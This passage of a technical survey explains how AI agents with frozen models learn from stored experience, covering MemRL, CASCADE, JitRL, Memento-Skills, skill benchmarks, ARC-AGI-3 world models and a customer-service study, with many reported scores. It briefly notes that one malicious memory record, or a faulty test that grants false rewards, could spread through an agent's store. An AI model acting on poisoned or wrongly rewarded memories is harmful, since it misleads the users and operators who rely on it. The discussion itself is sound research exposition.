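On the exam, MemRL raised the final-pass score from 35.7% to 57.0%, although the questions have little in common. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to memorisation, since the agent saw each question ten times. An agent that could learn only from its own earlier attempts at the same question solved 61.0% of the questions at least once, against 60.6% for MemRL. Zhang and colleagues also gave the finished exam memory, built with Gemini-3-pro, to Qwen3-235B, whose score rose from 15.0% to 53.1%. This shows that one model can use a memory built with another, but the memory already contained worked solutions to the test questions, so the result is weak evidence that general problem-solving methods also transferred.

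MemRL worked best when it scored memories on both similarity and utility. Performance peaked at λ = 0.5, levelled off early with similarity alone, and became erratic with utility alone. On the exam's computer-science questions, reading three of five candidate memories worked better than reading one of three or five of ten. Removing the z-scores and the minimum similarity raised the forgetting rate, the share of failures on tasks the agent had solved before, from 4.1% to 7.3%. MemP's rate was 5.1%.

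Records of failures were worth keeping, since they made up about 12% of the records in the highest range of utility. In one failure, the agent tried to change a login service's settings with a text-replacement command, which skipped the commented-out lines. The harness retrieved the reflection on this mistake 19 times in other attempts, all of which succeeded.

### Choosing cases: Memento and CASCADE

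MemRL stores one utility per record, whatever the request. Memento, an earlier web research agent by Zhou and colleagues, scores a record differently depending on the question. A planner model splits the question into subtasks, and an executor model carries them out with search and other tools. The harness saves each question as a case, along with the plan and whether the answer was right. A small neural network, separate from the language models, learns to predict the probability that the planner will succeed on a given question if it reads a given case.

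The cases helped, but learning to choose them added little. On a collection of about 3,200 research questions, Memento scored 80.4% with cases and 72.2% without. On three datasets that had contributed no cases, it gained 4.7 to 9.6 points. But in a separate comparison over five passes through the collection, the agent reached 84.47% with no cases, 84.85% with cases chosen by similarity, and 85.44% with cases chosen by the network. The agent without cases started at 78.65%, so most of the rise over the five passes did not come from the case memory. Showing the planner more cases also soon stopped helping. The score was 77.9% with one case, 78.5% with four and 78.1% with 32. The later Memento-Skills stores skills instead of cases.

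Both systems can misjudge records they rarely try. If MemRL reads a good record during two tasks that happen to fail, the record's utility stays low, the harness chooses others, and the record may never be tried again. *CASCADE* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and learns only about the machine he plays, so he has to divide his coins between the best machine so far and machines he knows too little about. In CASCADE, each stored case is a machine, and its payout depends on the request.

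For each request, the harness collects similar cases and scores them by

predicted success + c · uncertainty

The uncertainty is large when the harness hasn't tried a similar pairing of request and case, and c sets how much to explore. The model reads the one case with the highest score. The harness then uses the result to update the small prediction network. Unlike MemRL's running average, this method tracks the amount of evidence, because the uncertainty shrinks as similar trials accumulate.

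CASCADE has a "no-regret" guarantee. Regret is the gap between the agent's total successes and those of an ideal agent that always gives the best possible answer. No-regret means that the average regret per task approaches zero as the number of tasks grows. If total regret grew like the square root of the number of tasks, for example, it would be 10 after 100 tasks (one task in ten) and 100 after 10,000 (one in a hundred). Guo and colleagues split the regret on each task into a coverage gap, which arises when no stored case is good enough, and retrieval regret, which arises when the harness doesn't pick the best case it has. Storing every success is supposed to close the coverage gap, and the bandit method is supposed to reduce the retrieval regret.

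This guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The model's behaviour must stay the same, and the chance of success must depend only on the request and the case, through a function that the small network can represent. If Brandt changes how it bills, a case that used to work may start to fail, and its past record no longer predicts whether it will help. The store must also eventually contain, for each request, a case that leads the frozen model to a correct answer. Otherwise, regret keeps growing. Every method Guo and colleagues tried with the small Qwen3-4B failed on a medication task, and they conclude that learning needs some initial successes to build on. They leave to future work how a very large store behaves and what to forget. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average, so it doesn't limit the number of mistakes in the first weeks.

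The experiments are more informative than the guarantee. On 12 single-step tasks with Qwen3-32B, including diagnosis, legal prediction and database queries, choosing cases by similarity averaged 63.76% success and CASCADE averaged 66.68%. CASCADE's lead was larger on tasks with many steps. On questions about hospital records, the agent solved 20.75% without memory, 44.02% with similar cases and 55.76% with CASCADE. On web research, the figures were 50.63%, 53.29% and 66.51%. With ReAct, a stronger harness, CASCADE's lead in ALFWorld shrank to about one point. Here too, much of the benefit often comes from simply having relevant cases.

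### JitRL: changing the odds of an action

A record in the context can only influence the model if the model attends to it. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, ICML 2026) describes JitRL, a system that uses past experience to change the agent's choice of action directly. JitRL stores single steps instead of whole episodes. Each record contains a state (the agent's situation), the action it took, and a return (a number for how well things went from there).

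The returns come from a second model call. After an episode, an evaluator model reads the transcript and gives each step a score r, from −3 for a clearly harmful step to +3 for a clearly useful one on web tasks. The return of a step adds the scores of later steps at a discount:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

On the web tasks γ was 0.1, so later steps had little weight. The harness removes details from the state so that situations can be compared. For example, it replaces the customer number in a page's address with a placeholder, so the pages for editing customers 123 and 456 have the same address.

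At each new step, the model proposes a few actions, numbered 1, 2, 3, and the harness reads the log-probability that the model assigns to each number. These scores are called logits. The harness also adds any action that appears in the similar past states. It then works out the advantage of each action, that is, how much better than average it has been:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V is the average return over the most similar past states, and Q is the average over those in which the agent took action a. Suppose the agent is looking for customer reviews in a shop's administration site, and the harness finds ten similar past states. In six the agent clicked "Catalog", with an average return of −1, and in four it clicked "Marketing", with an average of +2. V is then 0.2, so the advantage is −1.2 for "Catalog" and +1.8 for "Marketing". The harness sometimes assigns an optimistic value to actions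 with no history so that the agent tries them.

Finally, the harness changes the logits:

z′(s, a) = z(s, a) + β · A(s, a)

and picks an action according to the new probabilities. Li and colleagues show this happening on the same search for reviews. The logit for "Catalog" fell from 0.90 to 0.40 and the one for "Marketing", where the site keeps its reviews, rose from 0.70 to 1.40. If these were the only two options, the chance of clicking "Marketing" would rise from 45% to 73%.

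Their main theorem concerns this last formula. Consider all the ways of changing the model's probabilities, and look for the one that maximises

expected advantage − (1/β) · KL(new ‖ old)

where the KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities depart from the old ones. The exact solution is to add β times the advantage to each logit. The harness can therefore calculate the best compromise between past experience and the model's own judgement in one step, without any training. But it is only the best compromise for the advantages that the harness has estimated, and the theorem does not make those estimates correct.

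Li and colleagues also prove that the estimates approach the true values as experience grows, under several assumptions. Similar states must have similar values, and errors in the recorded returns must average out to zero. The harness must compare ever more past states as the store grows and see each action many times, and the agent's behaviour must gradually settle. But in the main experiments, the harness compared ten past states regardless of the store's size. More importantly, if an evaluator model consistently misjudges a certain kind of step, its errors do not average out. The working system also divides the advantages by the largest one before applying them, which the theorem leaves out, so a trivial difference between two actions can move the logits as far as a large one.

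On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, the agent made five attempts at each task. With Gemini-2.5-flash, it averaged 46.98% with JitRL, 41.36% with full transcripts of past episodes in its context, and 35.63% with no learning. With JitRL, it reached 51.35% on the fifth attempt. JitRL also did better than no learning when the agent could only use memories from other tasks, with gains ranging from 1.5 points on GitLab to 18.6 on Reddit.

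More of the improvement comes from the retrieved experience than from the change to the logits. On the administration site, the agent solved 39.46% of tasks without learning and 48.35% when the harness added the retrieved experience to the prompt as text. Applying the experience to the logits raised this to 52.31%. On Reddit, the corresponding figures were 39.60%, 54.57% and 57.64%.

JitRL beats weight training in some comparisons but not others. Li and colleagues report 60.00% for JitRL and 46.06% for WebRL, a method that trains the model's weights on web tasks. But JitRL ran on Gemini-2.5-flash and had five attempts at each test task, while WebRL used an already trained Llama-3.1-70B. When both used that Llama model and learned only from separate training tasks, WebRL scored 46.06% and JitRL 40.88%. JitRL still did far better than the untrained model's 12.70%, and it cost about $200, compared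 with $9,900 for WebRL. With a smaller Llama model and both methods learning during the test, JitRL led by 32.97% to 27.27%. JitRL's strength is learning from little data. In the text adventure Zork 1, a conventional training method needed 3,200 episodes to come close to the score JitRL reached in 50.

JitRL needs the model's probabilities, which some providers do not reveal. The harness can instead ask the model to rate its confidence in each option from 0 to 100 and convert the ratings into logits. This makes JitRL usable with more models, but it relies on the model's self-reported confidence instead of its actual probabilities. JitRL also cannot find an action that the model would never propose, because every action in the store came from the model. *OLIVIA* (2026) takes a related approach, treating each choice of action by a frozen model as a bandit problem and updating only a light decision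 layer.

### Which record earned the reward?

MemRL's harness puts three or five records into the context and gives all of them the same update from a single reward at the end. Suppose the model reads the surcharge rule and two notes about matching totals, then handles an invoice correctly. All three utilities rise, although only the rule contributed. If ordinary invoices without surcharges follow, the notes are also in the context for those successes, and their utilities approach 1. The rule's utility may be 0.66 after three successes of its own. For the next surcharge invoice, the agent then retrieves the notes but not the rule, and wrongly rejects the invoice. That failure lowers the notes' utilities only to 0.7. They fall below the rule's after a second wrong rejection, provided there are no ordinary successes in between.

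Deciding what caused a success is called credit assignment, and it is difficult for single records as well as groups. Like ACE's counters, MemRL's utility reflects how often tasks succeed when the model reads a record, not how much the record helps. The agent in the MemRL experiments solved 86.0% of the database tasks without any memory. A useless record that it read only during such tasks would approach a utility of 0.86, while one that raised the success rate on a hard task from 10% to 40% would approach 0.40. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.861 between utility and success, with 21.5% of tasks succeeding in the lowest range of utility and 88.1% in the highest, but records that merely accompanied easy tasks would also produce such a correlation. The similarity filter reduces the problem because it mostly compares records from the same kind of task. JitRL reduces it further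 by subtracting the average return in similar states.

CASCADE normally avoids having to divide credit among cases by letting the model read only one, but this means the model sees less experience. When Guo and colleagues let the model read four cases, CASCADE overtook a weight-training method on the three tasks where it had been behind.

A direct test would be to run the task again without a given record. Zhang and colleagues suggest Shapley values, a method from game theory that calculates each player's contribution to a team by averaging the difference the player makes when joining every possible smaller team. With five records there are 32 combinations, and the agent would have to attempt the task with each of them, preferably several times. An operator could hardly do this after every invoice, but could do it occasionally for the records the harness retrieves most. In ACE's playbooks,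 cutting the text according to its measured effect raised the score by more than ten points, which suggests the extra runs can be worthwhile.

JitRL has a similar problem with steps, since an episode may contain dozens of actions and end in a single success or failure. Its evaluator model scores each step separately, which gives more detailed credit than a shared reward, but the evaluator can misjudge a step. The wrong score is then stored as a return and influences every similar decision until better evidence outweighs it. False rewards also persist in MemRL. If a faulty test passes, the records involved gain utility and the harness retrieves them more often. Zhang and colleagues warn that one malicious record could spread in this way, though an operator who notices it can delete it without harming the rest. For a customer-service agent, the reward might be a supervisor's verdict on a closed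 case, which can also be wrong.

One way to limit the damage is to treat a new lesson as provisional. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* that a rule drawn from a single step may help in the same episode but be too unreliable for later ones. Waiting to confirm the rule loses its immediate benefit, while reusing it freely spreads lessons that credit the wrong cause. Their system, StepLearn, lets the agent use a new rule at once and decides separately whether to trust it in the long term. In most settings, the agent did better even on its first attempt at a task.

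## Storing experience as skills: Memento-Skills

The records in MemRL and CASCADE mostly describe what happened in one task. A stored case might contain the Brandt invoice from March, the purchase order and the decision to pay. It helps with the next Brandt invoice, but it helps less when a cleaning company bills for parking on top of its agreed fee, because the supplier, amounts and line items are all different. The agent could still follow a procedure of matching each invoice line to a line of the order, listing the lines left over, and checking whether the contract allows them. Psychologists similarly distinguish episodic memory, which holds particular events, from procedural memory, which holds skills.

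A procedure transfers more easily than a record of the episode it came from because it leaves out the episode's details. But the agent has to guess which details were incidental, often from a single episode, and it may guess wrong.

In 2023 Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by writing short programs. After checking that a program had done its job, such as crafting a tool, Voyager saved it in a library for later programs to call. Agent Workflow Memory (2024), by Zora Zhiruo Wang and colleagues, extracts routines from past transcripts of agents that use websites and saves them as text, with placeholders instead of particular names or values. According to *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic later introduced a standard format for skills, which Cursor, GitHub and OpenAI's Codex have also adopted.

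### How Memento-Skills uses and repairs a skill

*Memento-Skills* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes its own skills. The paper's lead author also led the work on Memento, the web research agent that learned to choose among past cases. Each skill is a folder with a main file, SKILL.md, that explains what the skill is for and how to use it, plus the scripts and prompts that the steps need. The agent started with five basic skills, such as searching the web and running terminal commands.

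When a task arrives, a router searches the library and picks a skill. To keep the router from relying on similar wording alone, the researchers trained its embedding model on about 3,000 existing skills. For each skill, a language model wrote requests that needed it and others that sounded related but needed something else. Training moved the skill's embedding towards the first group and away from the second.

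On 140 invented requests, the trained router ranked the right skill first 60% of the time, compared with 54% for the same model before training and 32% for a keyword search. Training barely changed the agent's success rate on full tasks, which was 80% with the trained router, 79% with the untrained one and 50% with the keyword search.

If no skill fits, the agent can write one on the spot. Otherwise the model follows the steps in the folder, and a judge (another model call) compares the result with the correct answer. The harness tracks each skill's utility, which is the share of its uses that succeeded. Unlike MemRL's utility, this is a plain average, so it changes slowly once a skill has been used many times.

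After a failure, a model reads the transcript and the judge's explanation and identifies the one skill most responsible. If that skill has a low utility over enough uses, the model rebuilds it around a different approach or writes a new skill. Otherwise it edits the existing files, for example by adding a guard against the mistake. The harness also saves a general tip to include with later tasks. The agent then retries the task, up to a set number of times.

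To protect working skills, the harness generates a test case, runs it through the edited skill and has the judge score the result. If the skill fails, the harness restores the previous version.

### One skill, two revisions

Suppose the invoice agent has a skill called check-invoice, with a script that approves an invoice only if its total equals the order's. In March the script rejects Brandt's invoice because its total is €4,310 and the order's is €4,000. The judge, which has the accountant's verdict, marks the rejection wrong. The skill has worked in 45 of 50 uses, so the model edits it instead of replacing it. The model changes the script to add up only the invoice lines that appear on the order and list the others, and adds a step to SKILL.md for checking the others against the contract. The harness then tests the edited skill on a made-up invoice with a €120 surcharge, and keeps the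 edit because the skill handles the invoice correctly. The new step would also cover the cleaning company's parking fee, which the note about Brandt would not.

In May a supplier delivers part of a €6,000 order and bills €3,600 for it. The script rejects the invoice because the amounts differ. The model first changes the script to approve any invoice that does not exceed its order. The harness tests this with a second €3,600 invoice on the same order, which would bring the total billed to €7,200. The edited skill approves it, so the test fails and the harness restores the March version. In the next round the model changes the script to add up every invoice received for the order and compare the total with the order amount, and this version passes.

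The harness caught the bad repair only because its test happened to be a second invoice. If the test had been an ordinary part delivery, the bad version would have passed and the agent would have started to overpay. Memento-Skills tests an edit on one generated case, and its published procedure does not rerun the tasks the skill already handled.

Later systems do check old behaviour. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) tests whether a change helps now and preserves earlier successes before accepting it. *Self-Harness* (2026) checks that old abilities still work by running regression tests on both the tasks that prompted the edits and tasks held back from the editing. *Prime Agent* (2026) stores each version with the reason for the change so that it can undo bad edits.

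### What the learned skills were worth

The main experiments tested a frozen Gemini-3.1-Flash on GAIA, a set of practical questions that require browsing, using files and reasoning in several steps, and on a sample from Humanity's Last Exam. The baseline agent still retrieved and ran skills and collected feedback, but it never repaired or added skills in response to failures.

| | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
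|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 100 | 788 |
| Training score, first round | 65.1% | 30.8% |
| Training score, last round | 91.6% | 54.5% |
| New questions, baseline | 52.3% | 17.9% |
| New questions, full system | 66.0% | 38.7% |
| Skills at the end, starting from 5 | 41 | 235 |

As with MemRL, the new questions are the better test, because in training the agent retried the same questions, in this case with a judge that had the answers. Repairing and adding skills raised the score by 13.7 points on GAIA, about nine of its 65 test questions, and by 20.8 points on the exam. The experiments didn't include an agent without skills or a rival memory system, so they measure the gain from revising the skill library, not the whole gain from having one.

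On GAIA, the agent scored about as well on new questions as it had in its first training round, when it was still building its library. Most of the skills it had learned went unused in the test because no question was similar enough to trigger them. The questions in Humanity's Last Exam fall into eight subjects, and a skill refined on one biology question often helped with another. Jun Wang, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that transfer depends on how similar the tasks are, and recommended the method for structured workflows. On both benchmarks, the agent ended up with roughly one new skill for every three training questions, so many of its skills must be narrow, which fits Wang's explanation.

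The gains shrank with each round of training. *Memento-Skills* explains this with a bound on how far the agent can fall short of the best possible behaviour:

shortfall ≤ 2R/(1 − γ)² · (ε(r) + δ)

R is the largest possible reward and γ is the discount on later rewards. The distance r is the farthest a task can be from its nearest stored skill, ε(r) is the model's error when it applies a skill to a task that far away, and δ is the error from picking the wrong skill. Adding skills reduces r, but by less once the library covers most tasks. The bound is very loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the multiplier on the two errors is 200, but the shortfall can never exceed 10, so the bound is informative only when their sum is below 0.05.

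### Tests of skills that agents write

Zhong and colleagues built SkillLearnBench to compare ways of writing skills. It has 100 versions of 20 tasks, such as filling in court forms, fixing a security bug and planning a trip. An agent writes a skill from one version of a task, and a fixed agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 then uses it on every version of that task. They tested six models from Anthropic and Google as skill writers.

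| Skill | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 10.2% |
| Written in one pass | 30.4% |
| Revised after the agent's own review of an attempt | 31.1% |
| Revised with hints from a teacher model | 27.5% |
| Written through Anthropic's Skill Creator procedure | 27.3% |
| Written by people | 74.5% |

Zhong and colleagues kept only tasks that an agent usually failed without a skill and could solve with a human-written one, so the gap between 10% without a skill and 74.5% with a human-written one is partly a result of that selection. Comparing the human-written skills with the agents' skills is more informative. The agents' skills reached only 38.8% even with the best combination of model and method.

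Agent-written skills sometimes lowered the agent's success rate. On the trip-planning task, it succeeded on 40% of versions without a skill and averaged 3% to 17% with agent-written skills. On a task about sorting messy files, it succeeded on 33% without a skill and averaged 8% to 14% with agent-written ones. Both tasks are open-ended, and a fixed procedure can steer the agent away from a sensible solution. A larger model did not reliably write better skills. For a task about earthquakes and tectonic plates, Claude Opus 4.6 hard-coded the Pacific plate's name and one map projection into its skill, which then failed on versions about other plates. The smaller Sonnet 4.6 wrote a script that looked up the column names in the data and had fallbacks.

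Specific details can also determine whether a skill works. In a task about counting objects in a video, skills that agents wrote in one pass described the right method but didn't specify the matching threshold, and the agent succeeded 20% of the time. After rounds of questions to the teacher, one skill set the threshold at 0.9 and gave the exact command. Skills from this method averaged 53%, compared with 40% for human-written skills.

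Zhong and colleagues conclude that outside feedback improves a skill over several rounds, while an agent that reviews only its own work drifts. In a four-round experiment, limited to office tasks with Sonnet 4.6 as the writer, accuracy rose steadily with feedback from a teacher, but under self-review it rose once and then fell sharply. Across all tasks and models, the teacher's hints did slightly worse than a single pass, partly because the agent ignored about 40% of the skills they produced. The conclusion still agrees with ACE's results on FiNER, where the playbook hurt performance once the correct labels were removed.

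At least 98.9% of the agent-written skills contained only instructions, while a third of the human-written ones included scripts. This difference mattered in a task that required calibrating a simulation of a lake by running it many times and computing its error after each run. The agent-written skills described this loop correctly, but the agent had to improvise the code, and it succeeded at most 17% of the time. With the human-written skill, which supplied code for the search and the error calculation, the agent succeeded 80% of the time.

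### Continual Harness

A skill written as code can also save the agent from repeating the same reasoning. In Continual Harness, the agent keeps a prompt, a memory of facts, a library of skills (including Python programs) and a set of subagents, which are separate model calls with their own instructions. Every so often the same model, acting as a Refiner, reads the recent transcript, looks for problems such as walking in circles or failed tool calls, and edits all four parts. Play then continues from the same point, so the agent can learn from situations that arise only late in a long task.

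Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Continual Harness on Pokémon Red and Pokémon Emerald. In Emerald, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached all 31 milestones with Continual Harness for a median of $130, and 98% of them with a minimal harness for $215. The method needs a capable model, however. The small Flash-Lite reached 20% of the milestones with the minimal harness and at most 13% with Continual Harness.

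ARC-AGI-3 is a harder test of learning on the spot, a set of turn-based puzzle games without rules or a stated goal. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how few actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time. Karten, in a later post also titled *Continual Harness*, reports a score of 20.54% on the 25 public games, at a cost of $774. Saved skills produced 62% of the actions. Hermes, another agent harness with the same model, scored 8.25% for $5,674. It often wrote useful programs, threw them away, and later wrote them again.

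On the levels it completed, Continual Harness used 1.48 times as many actions as people, and Hermes used 15.3 times as many. This comparison favors Continual Harness, which stopped playing a game once a level had taken five times as many actions as people used. Hermes could continue for much longer, and it completed 70 levels to Continual Harness's 64.

### Writing down the rules of a game as a program

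An agent can go further and write a program that simulates the game. Suppose it sees that the right arrow moves a block one cell. It writes this rule as code and can then test plans in the program without taking actions in the real game. On the next level, the block stops at a red cell, although the program predicted it would move through. The agent changes the rule and then needs to check that the new version still explains everything it saw before.

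Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, addresses this by replay. A verifier starts the program from the first frame of the first level and feeds it every action the agent has taken so far. After each action, the 64 by 64 grid the program produces must exactly match the recorded one, so an edit that fits the newest observation but contradicts an old one fails. This check is much stricter than Memento-Skills' single generated test case, though it still covers only situations the agent has met. With GPT-5.5, the agent completed 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12%.

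In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), Rodionov then tested which parts of the design mattered. All four versions of the agent could write and run code. The first had to maintain a text description of the rules, and the second also had to maintain a program. The third had to simplify its program regularly, and the fourth did the same but also had tools for checking the program by replay.

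| Model and reasoning effort | Text | Program | Simplified program | Simplified program with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The version with replay came first every time, but it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens as the text version. Writing the rules as a program helped little without the checks, and with GPT-5.5 it made results worse. The agents played each game only once per setting, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. In one game, the replay version got stuck on a wrong idea and scored 4.76, while the text version scored 90.56.

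The choice of model mattered more than the form of the notes. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, the text version and the replay version both completed all 183 levels, scoring 95.97 and 98.77 respectively. By the end of July 2026, the top entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* had reached 100.0% on the public games. That agent, Tycho, keeps one growing conversation for each game and can have a separate builder write and test a program that encodes the rules.

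### Learning one game and learning many

Within a single game, an agent with fixed weights can work out unfamiliar rules and play about as efficiently as people do. The public games might have been in the training data of newer models, but GPT-6 Astra did as well on games that ARC Prize does not publish. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 99.9% on those games when the harness preserved its earlier reasoning between requests and condensed it when it grew long. It scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, even at a higher reasoning effort. OpenAI had reported the same effect with GPT-5.6 Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A strong model may not need a separate store of skills for one game if it can keep its earlier reasoning in context.

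In Rodionov's experiments, each game starts with an empty workspace, so the agent cannot use what it learned in the last game or be misled by it. Testing for learning across games would mean comparing an agent that keeps its library with the same agent starting fresh. Karten and colleagues made a similar comparison, but across runs of the same game, Pokémon Red. An agent that started with the harness from an earlier run and kept refining it needed fewer button presses for every milestone than one that started from scratch.

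Exact replay also needs an environment that responds the same way every time. The invoice agent could run last year's invoices through an edited script, since the accountant's verdicts are on file, but a customer-service agent could not replay an old conversation after changing its first reply, because the customer might have answered differently.

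## A customer-service agent that learns from verdicts and corrections

A customer-service agent cannot replay an old conversation, but its operator often finds out how the case ended. The customer confirms that the problem is solved, a check fails, or an expert resolves the case and records the right answer. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tests whether an agent whose underlying model is frozen can learn from this feedback. It compares a verdict, a single bit that marks the outcome right or wrong, with a correction, the full list of actions that would have solved the case.

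Their agent worked for a simulated financial company in the benchmark from *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026). In each of 97 tasks, the agent talks to a customer played by another language model with a hidden personality and goal. The agent's prompt contains no business rules, so the agent has to search about 700 interlinked policy documents to find out what the company allows and which tools are available, and then change the customer's records. A program compares the final database with the correct one, and the grading relies on a model's judgement in only one task.

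When Tablan and colleagues ran their study, the best models solved about 25% of the tasks, and only about 40% when the prompt already contained the necessary documents. Models have improved since, and by December 2026 the top score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* was 51.3%.

Each version of the agent attempted all 97 tasks in each of four rounds. The no-memory baseline kept nothing between rounds, while the learning versions started with an empty store and kept whatever they wrote. Every version could search all the company's policy documents, so any gain over the baseline had to come from the agent's own experience.

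### The store and how the agent reads it

The store was Spark, a memory service from The Memory Company, where all three researchers work. Spark runs on its own server, so many agents can share one store. Each record has a title, a short text and a query, the question a later agent would probably ask when it needs the record. Agents can also rate the records they retrieve, and Spark ranks search results by combining these ratings with relevance, much as MemRL combines utility with similarity. In the background, Spark filters out malicious and low-value records, merges duplicates, prunes old entries and derives general lessons from groups of related ones.

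The harness never adds records to the context automatically. A reminder attached to the customer's first message instructs the agent to search the store before it replies, and again if the situation changes. Before any consequential action, the agent must either follow a relevant verified rule or state why it does not apply. If a record conflicts with the policy documents, the documents take precedence.

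### What the agent may write

The agent can write to the store only after the conversation ends. If it tries earlier, the harness acknowledges the request but saves nothing. During the conversation, the agent has only its own belief that it is handling the case correctly, so a confident mistake would enter the store as knowledge.

Suppose a customer asks to cancel a credit card because of its annual fee, and the company's policy is to offer a free card first. The agent cancels the card and fails the task. If the agent learns from corrections, the model reads the correct sequence of actions and a comparison with its own. It then writes a rule such as "WHEN a customer wants to cancel a card because of the annual fee THEN offer to switch the account to the free card." If the agent learns from verdicts, the model receives only a verdict of failure, so the harness instructs it to write a warning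 such as "WHEN a customer wants to cancel a card because of the annual fee do NOT close the account."

The warning is less useful because the agent still has to discover the free card itself. But a failed verdict does not show what the right action was, and rules based on guesses can make an agent worse, as ACE's rules did on FiNER.

The agent must write one decisive rule per episode and may add a few further lessons. The rule's WHEN clause has to include the customer's goal and a behaviour that distinguishes the case from similar ones, because a later agent can act only on what it can observe. Following a rule meant for a similar case can do harm. *STRATA* (2026) reports that an agent solved a simulated science task without memory but received the lowest possible score with memory, because it retrieved a procedure for a similar task with the opposite goal and followed it word for word.

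The THEN clause must contain the exact tool names, products and amounts. After a failure with a correction, the harness checks the rule against the verified solution and does not save it if a critical value is missing. This guards against the loss of detail that Zahn and Chana found when models summarise. The instructions also ban untested exceptions, on the grounds that "hedged rules do not survive the next conversation". For example, a rule that ends "unless another card suits the customer better" would let the next agent go back to the original choice.

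After a success, the model receives a list of the actions that changed the database, because it might otherwise attribute the success to the last thing that happened, such as a closing transfer to a colleague. It can give a reason for a rule only if a tool result in the conversation supports it, and it cannot store names or account numbers.

Finally, the agent may not contradict or weaken a verified rule. If two similar situations need different actions, it can merge their rules into one rule with two branches, as long as it keeps both actions unchanged. This constraint strongly favours stability, which suits a benchmark where the policies never change.

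### Results

| Model | Feedback | Success rate | Tasks solved at least once | Hold rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | none | 6.4% | 13 | 0.61 |
| Mistral Large | verdicts | 10.3% | 16 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large | corrections | 17.0% | 32 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | none | 24.8% | 40 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | corrections | 39.7% | 62 | 0.83 |

Verdicts raised Mistral Large's success rate to 1.6 times the baseline, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. Mistral Large is an open-weights model that a company can run on its own machines. The 95% interval for the gain was 0.8 to 7.2 points for verdicts and 5.7 to 15.7 points for corrections. Tablan and colleagues did not test verdicts on the more expensive Claude Sonnet 5.

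The gains appeared only after the first round, as expected if the store caused them. In the first round, Mistral Large solved 6 tasks without memory, 5 with verdicts and 9 with corrections. By the fourth round, it solved 14 with verdicts and 23 with corrections, while its score without memory stayed flat. Sonnet 5 with corrections went from 26 tasks to 48.

The Mistral baseline failed 84 of the 97 tasks in all four attempts. The agent solved 22 of these at least once with corrections, and five with verdicts. The figure of 22 somewhat overstates the benefit of corrections. The published record of every attempt shows that the agent solved 13 of the 22 only once in four tries, and solved three of the 22 in the first round, before it had received any correction for them. The baseline could probably solve some of the 84 occasionally but happened to fail them four times, so a second run without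 memory might also have solved a few.

The hold rate measures retention as the probability that an agent that has just solved a task will solve it again in the next round. An agent without memory also has a hold rate above zero because it repeatedly solves tasks it finds easy, so the 0.88 for verdicts should be compared with the baseline's 0.61. Both rates are based on few cases, with 23 repeat successes out of 26 for the agent with verdicts and 11 out of 18 for the baseline.

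The agent learned more tasks from corrections than from verdicts, but it retained them less reliably, at 0.65. This is probably because with verdicts it mostly repeats solutions it found by itself, while with corrections it also attempts long procedures it could not have worked out alone, where a single mistake causes failure. Sonnet 5 retained its solutions more reliably with corrections (0.83) than without memory (0.70).

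On the benchmark's strictest measure, Mistral Large gained nothing. The measure, pass^k, is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the four, all succeeded. If an agent solved a task in c of its four attempts, the task contributes

C(c, k) / C(4, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. An agent that fails once, reads the correction and then succeeds three times gets 0.75 for k = 1, 0.5 for k = 2, 0.25 for k = 3 and 0 for k = 4. All three Mistral versions scored 3.1% on pass^4, or three tasks out of 97. Tablan and colleagues point out that this measure penalises an agent for failing before anyone has taught it anything, and they use the hold rate instead. That is reasonable for judging learning, though a company that cannot afford the first failure will still care about pass^4.

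### The same 97 tasks

The agent attempted each task four times, so it may have stored the answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the store contains rules about situations, that the simulated customer behaves differently each time, and that the agent never sees the customer's hidden goal and has to recognise when a rule applies. They also note that a second model could use the rules. With corrections, Mistral Large failed in every round on three of the 13 tasks that the baseline had solved. They attribute such losses to chance, but also suggest that general rules, unlike cached answers, would be expected to misfire occasionally.

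Late in the first round, the store already held lessons from most of the other tasks, yet the agent did no better on new tasks than the baseline did. It had learned to handle particular situations without getting better at banking in general. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, in which each task depends on its own decisive rule, and say that they did not measure generalisation to new kinds of task. The result still applies to the many support desks that see the same few dozen problems every week.

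For work that does not repeat, the gains are smaller. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a stream of 1,800 AI research tasks and another of 2,000 office tasks. The tasks in each stream shared skills and materials, but the agent attempted each task once and received one score and one comment. The agents ran on a small model, Gemma4-E4B-IT. On a scale of 0 to 100, CASCADE, the method that chooses cases by predicted success, scored 2.49 points higher than the agent without memory on the research tasks and 0.92 higher on the office tasks. EvoSkill, which turns feedback into skills, scored 1.07 and 6.50 points lower than the agent without memory.

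A larger model might do better. Tan and colleagues looked into the weak results and found that small models often did not read the stored skills, and sometimes could not carry them out even when they were in the prompt.

### One run of the maker's own product

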